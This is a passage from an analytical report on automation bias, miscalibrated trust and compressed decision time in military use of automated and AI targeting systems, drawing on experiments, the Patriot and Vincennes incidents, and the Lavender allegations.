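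The students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it. It announced 94 per cent of events, and their average guess was 81 per cent.

The experiment is a limited guide to war because the participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and nothing bad happened if they pressed the wrong button. But professional pilots have done no better in at least one simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alerting system gave a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Virtually all of the pilots still shut down an engine, then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

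### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that people follow a machine's advice to avoid the effort of checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

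People who use a computer as a shortcut might see contrary evidence and discount it because they think the computer knows better, or they might never look for it. Skitka tested this by giving 70 students the contrary evidence, so they didn't have to look for it. The students read about a pilot whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. In each of 18 versions, they were told exactly how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer and chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors mostly fail to look for other evidence.

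That would help designers, since it is easier to show an operator a contradictory reading than to change how the operator weighs it. But reading a written scenario is very different from working at a console, where someone under stress can glance at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots, when describing how they had reached a decision, tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. An accident board that relies on an operator's memory may therefore believe that a check took place when it did not.

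In two of the other scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, one source recommended doing something and the other recommended doing nothing. Students tended to follow whichever source recommended action, especially if inaction might be dangerous. Targeting software usually recommends action too, so some apparent deference to a machine may be a preference for acting when in doubt.

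Reduced monitoring better explains omission errors. People watch less for problems when a machine is monitoring for them, and if the machine misses one, there is no incorrect prompt to make them suspicious. The 1999 comparison strongly supports this explanation because both groups faced the same six unannounced events.

The third mechanism is shared responsibility. People often put less effort into a task when others share it, and they may treat a computer as one of the others. In the 1999 experiment, students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. They gave that answer after the trials, so some may have been excusing their mistakes.

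Skitka's second experiment provides stronger evidence. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, although the co-pilot also did arithmetic problems. The second person made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Armed forces often rely on a second person's approval as a safeguard, as when a commander approves a strike that a targeting officer has accepted. If both assume that the software or the other person has checked, the second approval adds little protection.

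### From nine countries to West Point

There was little experimental evidence specific to militaries until two linked studies used a task closer to military work. The earlier one, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, with either ten or seven seconds to answer. The last five were harder because one of these features was completely hidden. After answering, participants usually received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained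 or still in testing and training, and they randomized whether its advice was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. The results fit this. People with the least AI background had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent among those with a middle level of background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most.

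But some people changed from a wrong answer to a right one, so changing an answer doesn't always mean relying too much on the AI. The participants also had good reason to listen. They got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The curve shows who was most willing to listen to an AI, but it is weaker evidence of who listened too much.

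In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) analysed right and wrong advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who had been to university and were 25 or younger. They counted only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see everything they needed to check the advice.

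| Result | Cadets | Civilians | Trials in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | All easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Predicted chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier trials with wrong AI advice |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | All easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong |

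The first two rows describe the same behaviour, but the first includes trials in which the AI's advice was correct and the second leaves them out. About half of the advice was correct, so leaving those trials out roughly doubles the percentages. The predictions in the second row also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background, and are the better guide to what happens when the machine is wrong. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two predictions (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians) do not overlap.

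The cadets' real advantage may be larger. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only participants whose first answer was right. Cadets probably had more right first answers to abandon, since they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against the civilians' 52 per cent. On the other hand, a civilian who dropped a lucky guess on an AI's advice was hardly being careless.

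The third row is supposed to measure algorithm aversion, the rejection of machine advice that deserved to be followed. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was equally common in the two groups and much more common than automation bias. Aversion can be dangerous. They cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues say the crew had rejected the ship's correct identification of the aircraft.

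However, the 45 per cent figure is poor evidence for their conclusion. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so the figure means that participants kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten of those. Many of them had presumably been right to begin with, but the count apparently includes them along with any who kept a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. A count of only the trials in which a participant began with the wrong answer would show how much good advice each group ignored.

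### How far the cadet results go

The West Point study is the best evidence so far that future officers may resist wrong advice better than other people their age, but it is much weaker evidence of why. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and exposure to AI as explanations. Cadets did know more about AI than the civilians, but in the statistical model only being in the West Point group predicted who would follow wrong advice, while AI background and trust in AI did not. The difference could come from training, the kind of person who gets into West Point, or greater motivation to do well on a military task.

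The samples differ in other ways. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI chatbots became familiar to many people in between. The civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit.

A more serious problem is that the task bears little resemblance to using a working system. Participants saw ten aircraft, and the advice was wrong about half the time. A fielded system would be right far more often over months of use, which is when people stop checking its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, while Patriot crews had years to learn to trust their equipment before it gave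 them wrong information.

The participants also had to give their own answer before they saw any advice. That makes the results easy to interpret, but it forces people to do some of the work that automation bias leads them to skip. A targeting officer whose screen opens with a recommendation already on it has no first answer to defend, so the rate of commission errors in such a job could well be higher than 8 per cent.

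The study could not test omission errors, because participants never had a chance to correct something after the adviser had given no advice. It also included no one with a long military career. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and leave non-commissioned officers, other services and mid-career officers to future research. Experience might make serving officers more sceptical, or years of successful use might make them less so.

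### Experts on familiar tasks

Research outside the armed forces gives some reason to expect experienced people to show less automation bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) examined why studies of AI advice disagree. Nine of the studies they collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts doing work that fitted their jobs. Three other studies of experts on realistic tasks found only a weak bias.

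If this is right, some laboratory results reflect the participants' boredom more than the machines' influence. But the review compares a few studies that differed in many ways at once, and the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were experts doing a familiar task. Expertise probably helps most when the expert can see at a glance that the advice is wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues measured this bias more directly. They had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases they abandoned an initially correct assessment after seeing wrong AI guidance. This rate was close to the 6 to 11 per cent found in earlier medical studies. Those with more professional experience relied on the AI less. The bias was small but still present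 in a task very similar to the pathologists' real work.

The 7 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold in a targeting cell, because these percentages depend on how often the machine is wrong, how often people start out right and which trials the researchers count. The medical studies do show that a system can improve experts' average performance and still lead them to abandon some correct answers.

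### Language models that cite their sources

The older aids gave little more than a prompt. A language model can also write a paragraph supporting its answer and attach references, which the user can check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use such references well. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer.

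With the model's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Across 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65 per cent of the time.

That average combines two very different results. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 per cent) when no source seemed to support the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35 per cent) when at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so harder questions may account for part of the gap.

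These physicians did not accept answers blindly. Chanda and colleagues argue that true automation bias would have brought resistance to wrong advice close to zero. The physicians looked at the evidence, as instructors would want, but the model had chosen that evidence. The Patriot batteries that confirmed each other's false missile in 2003 had a similar problem because their radars were of the same type. If a staff officer asks a language model about an enemy unit and checks the answer by reading only the reports the model cites, the check is not independent.

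### What reduces the bias

In Skitka's second experiment, telling students that they must check an automated aid did not significantly reduce their errors. The experimenters told one group that they could verify the aid's prompts and another that they must. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every prompt, but this reminder did not significantly reduce errors either.

Teaching students about automation bias itself worked better. Those who learned what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. This is a useful improvement, but they still followed wrong advice more than 40 per cent of the time. The teaching had no effect on omission errors. The experiment also lasted only one session, so it cannot show whether the benefit would last through six months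 of correct prompts.

Making people accountable has a mixed record. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots they would be accountable for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, double-checked more often and made fewer errors. But conscientiousness may explain both the feeling and the checking, in which case a commander can't produce the same effect by ordering people to be accountable.

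Designers of AI systems often use explanations to counter automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software, summarises research showing that explanations can increase people's over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If an AI mistakes logs on a lorry for launch tubes, drawing a box around them may help, because an officer can see the error at once. Three fluent paragraphs on why an enemy brigade will attack from the north are much harder to check, and may only make the conclusion more persuasive.

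The same summary reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. Targeting software could show an officer the video but hide the model's label and confidence score until the officer has entered a judgement. This slows every decision, including the large majority in which the model is right, and a missile crew may not have the time. It is more practical in a headquarters that chooses targets over hours.

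All of these measures act on the operator or the screen. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that organisations can also create the bias through their training, procedures and doctrine, and use the Army's management of Patriot as their example. An operator whose unit rewards quick acceptance of the system's recommendations will probably learn to accept them quickly, despite an hour's lesson on automation bias.

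Omission errors remain the harder problem. Having officers form a judgement before they see a recommendation can help only when the software makes one. When the software misses a launcher, it shows nothing, so nothing prompts the officer to stop and check. The only protection is for somebody to keep watching the raw video, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

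## Miscalibrated trust: believing a system more or less reliable than it is

Whether an operator should check a machine's advice depends partly on how likely the advice is to be wrong. No console displays that likelihood, so the operator has to estimate it. Trust calibration is how closely an operator's belief about a system's reliability matches its actual reliability in the conditions at hand. A targeting officer who thinks one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, when the true figure is one in five, will skip checks that are well worth making, even if the officer is conscientious and weighs the drawbacks of checking sensibly.

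### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as someone's attitude that a person or machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. The attitude rests on beliefs about what the machine can do. Reliance is a behaviour, which trust influences along with workload, self-confidence and time. An operator may trust an automatic mode and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

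People can also rely on a machine they have a low opinion of. The students in Skitka's 1999 experiment underrated their monitoring aid and still followed most of its wrong prompts. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, reported that officers can approve such technologies without trusting them. Reviewers therefore can't predict what operators will do from a survey of trust alone, or infer what operators believed from a count of accepted recommendations.

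Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. Overtrust can lead people to leave a faulty system in control. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did this when the ship's navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust can lead people to reject a system that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

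Trust in a system can be right on average but wrong in the particular conditions where the system is used. Suppose a model that finds rocket launchers in drone video is right 98 per cent of the time by day and 70 per cent at night. An officer who works equal shifts of each and assumes 84 per cent throughout is right about the average, but will make needless checks by day and approve bad strikes at night. The officer's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, because it doesn't follow what a particular function can do at a particular time. Patriot crews needed specificity in 2003, because the system was good at detecting ballistic missiles but much worse at recognising that an aircraft wasn't one.

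Choosing suspicious people as operators might not help. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust as a machine's performance changes, though they say this needs more research.

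### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose that a test report describes a missile-warning system as 99.9 per cent accurate. A crew might well assume that when the system reports a missile, there almost certainly is one. They could be badly wrong, because the share of alarms that are real also depends on the base rate: how common missiles are among everything the system examines. Bayes' rule combines the two:

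P(missile | alarm) = [P(alarm | missile) × P(missile)] ÷ [P(alarm | missile) × P(missile) + P(alarm | friendly) × P(friendly)]

Here P(missile | alarm) is the chance that an object is a missile, given that the system has raised an alarm about it. The numerator measures correct alarms, and the denominator measures all alarms, correct and false.

The 2003 war in Iraq supplies realistic numbers. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so missiles made up roughly one in 4,600 of the total. Suppose that a system detected every missile and raised a false alarm on one friendly sortie in 1,000. (This rate is hypothetical and is not a measurement of Patriot.) The nine missiles would produce nine correct alarms, and the 41,000 sorties would produce 41 false ones. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

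(1 × 0.00022) ÷ (1 × 0.00022 + 0.001 × 0.99978) ≈ 0.18

Only 9 of the 50 alarms, or 18 per cent, would be real, even though the system classified 99.9 per cent of all objects correctly. If there were fewer friendly aircraft in the sky, its alarms would deserve much more trust.

| Missiles | Friendly sorties | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 0.1 | 99% |
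| 9 | 9,000 | 9 | 50% |
| 9 | 41,000 | 41 | 18% |

The Army had prepared its crews for something like the top row, a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft in the area. A crew whose trust in the system was well calibrated for that war could overtrust the same system in the war they fought.

Patriot's actual record also looks very different depending on the denominator. Its two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties amount to one per 20,500, which sounds excellent, but they were also 18 per cent of its 11 firings, which sounds terrible. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence, since that 18 per cent was the share of alarms that were right and this is the share of firings that were wrong.) Someone planning flights over Iraq would want to know the risk per sortie. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often an apparent missile is real, which they can't infer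 from a low error rate per sortie.

Rare events cause the same problem outside war. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed that a car's collision warning can have a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, yet still be wrong most of the time when it sounds, because collisions are so rare. People who hear enough false warnings may start to ignore the alarm, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. When real events are rare, an operator who knows only the accuracy figure will therefore believe an alarm too readily, while one who has sat through dozens of false alarms may ignore a real one. The Patriot officers who saw fifteen apparent missiles on one screen and did nothing were probably right, but they would also have done nothing if one of the fifteen had been real.

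Engineers can't easily remove the problem by improving the system. For 90% of alarms to be real in a campaign with nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, the system could make no more than one false alarm. For 99%, the limit would be about one false alarm in 450,000 sorties. Engineers can reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold of evidence for reporting a missile, but the system will then miss more missiles.

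Crews also cannot learn the odds from experience. The 50 alarms in the hypothetical case, spread over the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the theatre, average less than one per battery during the 30-day campaign. Somebody above the battery has to collect the figures and pass them down.

All of these calculations use sorties as a rough count of the chances to make a mistake. Many aircraft never came within range of a Patriot, while others crossed the coverage of several batteries, each of which observed them repeatedly. The two shootdowns also understate how often the system was wrong, since crews saw other false missiles and held their fire. The number of missiles is uncertain too. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes an analyst, Victoria Samson, who found 23 Iraqi launches documented in the Army's own report. If all 23 had triggered correct alarms, most alarms in the hypothetical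 case would still have been false, with only 23 of 64, or 36 per cent, being real.

The base rate complicates the claim that both kinds of red team miss such failures. A plan-focused red team exists to question assumptions such as a heavy missile attack, so it could have asked what would happen if there were few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft. But working out how far a crew should trust an alarm also requires the system's false-alarm rate, which comes from technical testing, so the plan team and the technical team would each have had only half of the information needed.

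### The USS *Vincennes*

The USS *Vincennes* is the usual example of the opposite mistake, too little trust in a machine that was right. On 3 July 1988 the American warship was fighting Iranian boats in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz. Its Aegis combat system helps a crew track and classify aircraft and choose weapons against them. The crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

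The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. *Machine Failing* says that the system showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* goes further and says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Overriding a correct identification would mean rejecting the system's conclusion, whereas a crew that has only a series of correct altitude readings must draw the conclusion itself and can fail to do so without distrusting the system.

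The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* the year before, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. The Navy and Congress blamed what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people unconsciously ignore or misread evidence that doesn't fit the situation they expect. In Bayesian terms, the crew started with a high prior probability that an approaching aircraft was hostile.

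Later analysts put more weight on the volume of information and how Aegis displayed it. The screen didn't show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, had pressed the manufacturer for an indicator in the 1970s and recalls screaming at his boss about it. Alternatively, somebody may have mistaken the aircraft's falling range for its altitude.

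A reconstruction by a naval officer, Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, suggests that the *Vincennes* crew trusted the display too much, the opposite of the usual lesson. Aegis labels each object with a track number, and on this account it automatically gave the airliner a new one. The computer then matched the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received correct information about the wrong aircraft, which really was descending. If that is what happened, they assumed that the number still referred to the airliner, and no alert warned them that it had changed.

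Some direct evidence of distrust comes from a *Newsweek* investigation, cited in *Machine Failing*, which reported that the ship's tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen instead of using it to display possible threats. But this concerns one man and doesn't explain why several crew members said the aircraft was descending. Kahn and colleagues themselves say the crew did not seem to recognise the information. *Machine Failing* argues that poor software development causes military accidents, which gives it a reason to favour the design explanations, and it presents the track-number account only as a possibility. Even so, the *Vincennes* case is better evidence that people can misread a correct machine than that they distrusted one.

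The Navy had little basis for predicting how a crew would interpret Aegis in combat. Government auditors who examined the programme before the shootdown found its sea trials unrealistic because crews could work out roughly where and when the test threats would appear and what type they would be. Good scores would have shown how well crews used the system when they already knew what to expect.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

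Kahn and colleagues, who work at a Georgetown University research centre, compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles, and both can fire without human input. In 2002, official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. In the Navy, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's choices favoured the system's decisions, while the Navy's favoured decisions made by people.

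Navy training also encouraged doubt about the identification-friend-or-foe equipment. A 1991 manual warned that it might be faulty and told crews to send as many air units as possible to look at an aircraft that didn't reply. But if time was short, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy", even though the equipment might be at fault. Where friendly and civilian aircraft greatly outnumber attackers, most of those that fail to reply may well be harmless, as the RAF Tornado was in 2003.

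The difference between the services is also partly technical, although Kahn and colleagues stress how similarly the two systems work. Their comparison shows that an Aegis crew can separately turn on functions that query aircraft in a given area, assign identities, and remove false tracks such as weather, whereas Patriot has a single automatic identification mode. An Aegis crew that trusts the computer to filter out storms but not to recognise a fighter can turn on one function without the other, but a Patriot crew with equally specific doubts had few ways to act on them, as Hawley complained.

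The comparison can't show which approach is safer. It sets one shootdown in 1988 against two in 2003, in different wars and missions, and doesn't include how often each system faced a similar decision. Kahn and colleagues conclude only that either policy can fail.

### What American officers trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how far they would trust various uses of AI. The services draw their future generals and admirals from such officers, most of whom were between 36 and 55. In October 2023, each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians it killed and soldiers it saved, and who regulated it. The officers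 rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Average trust was 0.59 at the lowest level of precision and 0.70 at the highest. It was also higher when people and machine shared control (0.68) than when the technology was fully autonomous (0.59). Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Raising them from the lowest level to the highest reduced trust by 0.31, to an average of 0.47. Trust varied little with whether the AI operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or with which other countries had it.

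These officers' trust depended on more than a system's performance. International regulation raised their trust by 0.09 or 0.10, depending on the statistical model, nearly as much as the 0.11 gained from raising precision from the lowest level to the highest. Regulation doesn't make a classifier more accurate, though an officer might reasonably take it as a sign that someone had tested the system. The ratings seem to reflect both whether the officers expected a system to work and whether they approved of its use.

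One officer wanted strike systems that have no accountable human to achieve "precision above 95 percent accuracy", but precision and accuracy can mean very different things. If precision is the share of alarms that are real, 95 per cent is a demanding standard. If the officer meant that the system should classify 95 per cent of objects correctly, almost all of its alarms could still be false. Using the numbers from Iraq, a system that misjudged one friendly sortie in twenty would raise 2,050 false alarms for nine real missiles, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real.

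The experiment shows what raises or lowers officers' trust but not whether that trust is well calibrated, because the technologies were imaginary and had no error rate to compare it with. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which combines the belief and the behaviour that Lee and See separate. He presents the results as evidence about advice to strategic leaders, but this evidence is indirect because the officers read about technology used on a battlefield. He acknowledges that the survey couldn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

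*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) describes service members as questioning the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a near-peer. The experiment's scores suggest less scepticism, since every average the paper discusses is above the midpoint of the scale, except the one for the most civilian deaths. Some officers expressed firm doubts in their comments, and one wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Someone who holds that view would be miscalibrated if the AI became good enough to deserve full trust.

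Survey answers may also be a poor guide to how people behave after months with a working system. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023), Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, two serving American officers and a researcher, note that drivers often take more risks in cars they believe to be safe. Drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster and followed other cars more closely than drivers without them. Later research found a less clear link between safety measures and risk-taking than early studies had, but a targeting officer could plausibly check less as a system's good record grew. Christianson and colleagues therefore want armed forces to monitor the operators' performance as well as the AI's.

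They also recommend teaching operators how likely failures are, because people judge risks more accurately when they know the odds. This seems sensible, and for Patriot crews it would have meant teaching the base rate as well as the error rate. There is less evidence that such training works on soldiers. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the West Point results as evidence that it does, but the study compared cadets with civilians, not trained cadets with untrained ones.

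### Orders to trust the system

One objection to calling the operators in the 2003 shootdowns biased is that they were following orders. The Army had told them to fight in automatic mode by default and trained them to trust the software. A lieutenant at a console had no independent way to learn the system's error rate and had seen too few real alarms to estimate it. On this view, it was reasonable for the operators to believe what the Army taught, and the error was the organisation's.

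Trust is miscalibrated when a person's belief about a system's reliability does not match the facts, and a person can hold a false belief for good reasons. Saying that a crew overtrusted Patriot therefore describes what they believed without blaming them for it. An investigator who finds overtrust still has to ask where it came from, and in 2003 most of it came from the Army's training and doctrine.

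An order controls what people do more directly than what they believe. Two crews might both leave a system in automatic mode because they have been told to, even though the first believes the system's classifications are almost always right and the second has seen false tracks all week and obeys with misgivings. The second crew's trust may be well calibrated, and it will start checking the classifications as soon as the Army changes the order. If the new order requires explicit consent to every engagement, the first crew will consent at once, without checking.

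Orders also leave room for judgement more often than the objection implies. The rules of engagement permitted the crew that fired on the Tornado to fire in self-defence, but there is no statement in the published findings that they had to. The officers who held fire on the second F/A-18 had been ordered to launch. The operators' trust in the system, and not just the Army's, affected what happened.

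Attributing the error to the organisation also does not establish what kind of error it was. Commanders may themselves overestimate a system. Christianson and colleagues describe something similar in the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019. Boeing trusted new flight-control software partly because earlier systems had been reliable, and the regulator trusted Boeing. Or commanders may know the error rate and accept it. The Defense Science Board mentions fears in 2003 that Iraqi missiles carried chemical warheads, and a commander with such fears might knowingly accept some risk to friendly aircraft. Better calibration would not change that decision, because it would be a judgement about which mistake is worse.

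The 2003 record is more consistent with overestimating the system's reliability than with knowingly accepting the risk of misclassification. A commander who had knowingly accepted that risk would have had strong reason to warn the crews, but their training never included what the Army's operational tests had found.

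## Compressed decision time: approving faster than anyone can check

An operator who knows how often a system is wrong still needs time to act on that knowledge. By Hawley's estimate, even a Patriot crew with perfectly calibrated trust would have had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Decision tempo is the rate at which people must make decisions, which limits the time they have to check each one.

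### Who sets the deadline

A crew facing an incoming missile must decide before it arrives, so most of the checking has to happen before the war. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) makes this point about automated air defences, which complete engagements without human intervention but only within narrow limits and against parameters that people set in advance. In 2003 the parameters for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and crews could not have rewritten them in ten seconds.

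A headquarters working from a target list sets its own pace. If it plans to strike 1,000 buildings tomorrow, it has chosen both the number and the day. When the target is a warehouse that will still be there on Thursday, delay does almost no harm unless the commander's timetable depends on striking sooner.

Many cases fall in between. A mobile rocket launcher may drive off in fifteen minutes. Even fixed targets can justify a simultaneous attack, because the enemy will move people and equipment once the first bombs land. So a planner may have a sound military reason for a very fast first day. But that reason is strong for some targets on the list and weak for others, and the timetable usually covers all of them.

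### Review time for 1,000 targets

Reviewers generally make fewer mistakes when they have more time, but with diminishing returns. In the first few minutes, a reviewer can see whether the coordinates match the building in the file. Another ten minutes might turn up a recent photograph, and a second hour may only confirm what the reviewer already knows. Cutting a review from ten minutes to five may therefore do much more harm than cutting it from two hours to one.

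The time available follows from simple arithmetic:

minutes per review = (reviewers on duty × hours × 60) ÷ (targets × reviews per target)

Suppose a headquarters has 24 hours to review 1,000 targets, and each target needs one reviewer. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, there are 28,800 minutes of review time, or 28.8 minutes per target. If the headquarters has only 20 reviewers in all, and each works a 12-hour shift, that falls to 14.4 minutes.

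To see what this does to accuracy, suppose also that 5 per cent of the targets are wrong and that every ten minutes of checking halves the chance that an error is still undetected. (Both numbers are invented.)

| Targets | Reviewers per target | Minutes for each review | Wrong targets on the list | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 28.8 | 50 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 2, who must agree | 14.4 | 50 | 7 if they check independently, 18 if the second follows the first |
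| 3,000 | 1 | 9.6 | 150 | 77 |
| 3,000 | 2, who must agree | 4.8 | 150 | 77 if they check independently, 108 if the second follows the first |

Tripling the list leads to eleven times as many wrong approvals, because the list contains three times as many errors and reviewers have a third as long to check each item. To keep the original 28.8 minutes per item, the headquarters would need 60 reviewers on duty instead of 20.

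Requiring two people to agree doesn't help here, even if they work independently, because they have to share the same total review time. If the second person just follows the first, the result is worse than having one reviewer. Skitka's finding that pairs of students caught no more errors than individuals suggests this is a real danger. A second reviewer would still help if the headquarters added staff for the role, or if the second person had different information.

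An average can also understate or overstate the time available to check a target. If 500 of the 1,000 targets are obviously military and need only five minutes each, reviewers can spend over 52 minutes on each of the others. But if 300 targets arrive in one hour, the same 20 people have four minutes for each, even if few arrive during the rest of the night.

The biggest objection to this arithmetic is that reviewers rarely start from nothing. Armed forces prepare many targets months or years before a war, and analysts may have spent days on a file before it reaches the final list. The last reviewer then only has to confirm that nothing important has changed, and half an hour is ample for that. But someone still has to make that check, and it matters more the older the file is.

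### Approval without checking

A formal approval step can remain long after reviewers have stopped doing the checks behind it. Suppose a reviewer's full procedure is to read the file, open a recent satellite photograph, look for schools and hospitals nearby, and telephone the analyst who wrote the entry. When the list of targets doubles, the reviewer probably drops the telephone call first, because the analyst may not answer. The reviewer then stops looking for nearby schools and hospitals, then stops opening the photograph, and eventually reads only the summary. The reviewer still clicks "approve" each time, because the software won't send the target forward otherwise.

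Afterwards, the log looks much as it did when the reviewer was doing all four steps, with a name and a time against every target. An investigator could look for very short reviews or an approval rate close to 100 per cent, but neither is conclusive. A good list ought to have a high approval rate, and a reviewer who studied a target last week may need only a minute today.

This is why having a person make the final decision is little assurance of human control. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said that a person made the final decision on every strike, as AI Directory reported. He may well have been right, but that would not resolve the concern witnesses raised with Congress in September, that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can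 authenticate, critics warn*.

Reviewers also need time for policy questions, which involve more than confirming an identity. Summers explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, while a policy adviser considers whether it is a good idea. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or turn a local community against the force that needs its help. A reviewer can't judge those risks from a photograph, and is unlikely to raise them in a five-minute review.

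### The Lavender dispute

The best-known allegation of approval without checking concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing anonymous intelligence officers, reported that Lavender marked people as suspected militants and that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its output. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's claim that Lavender was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

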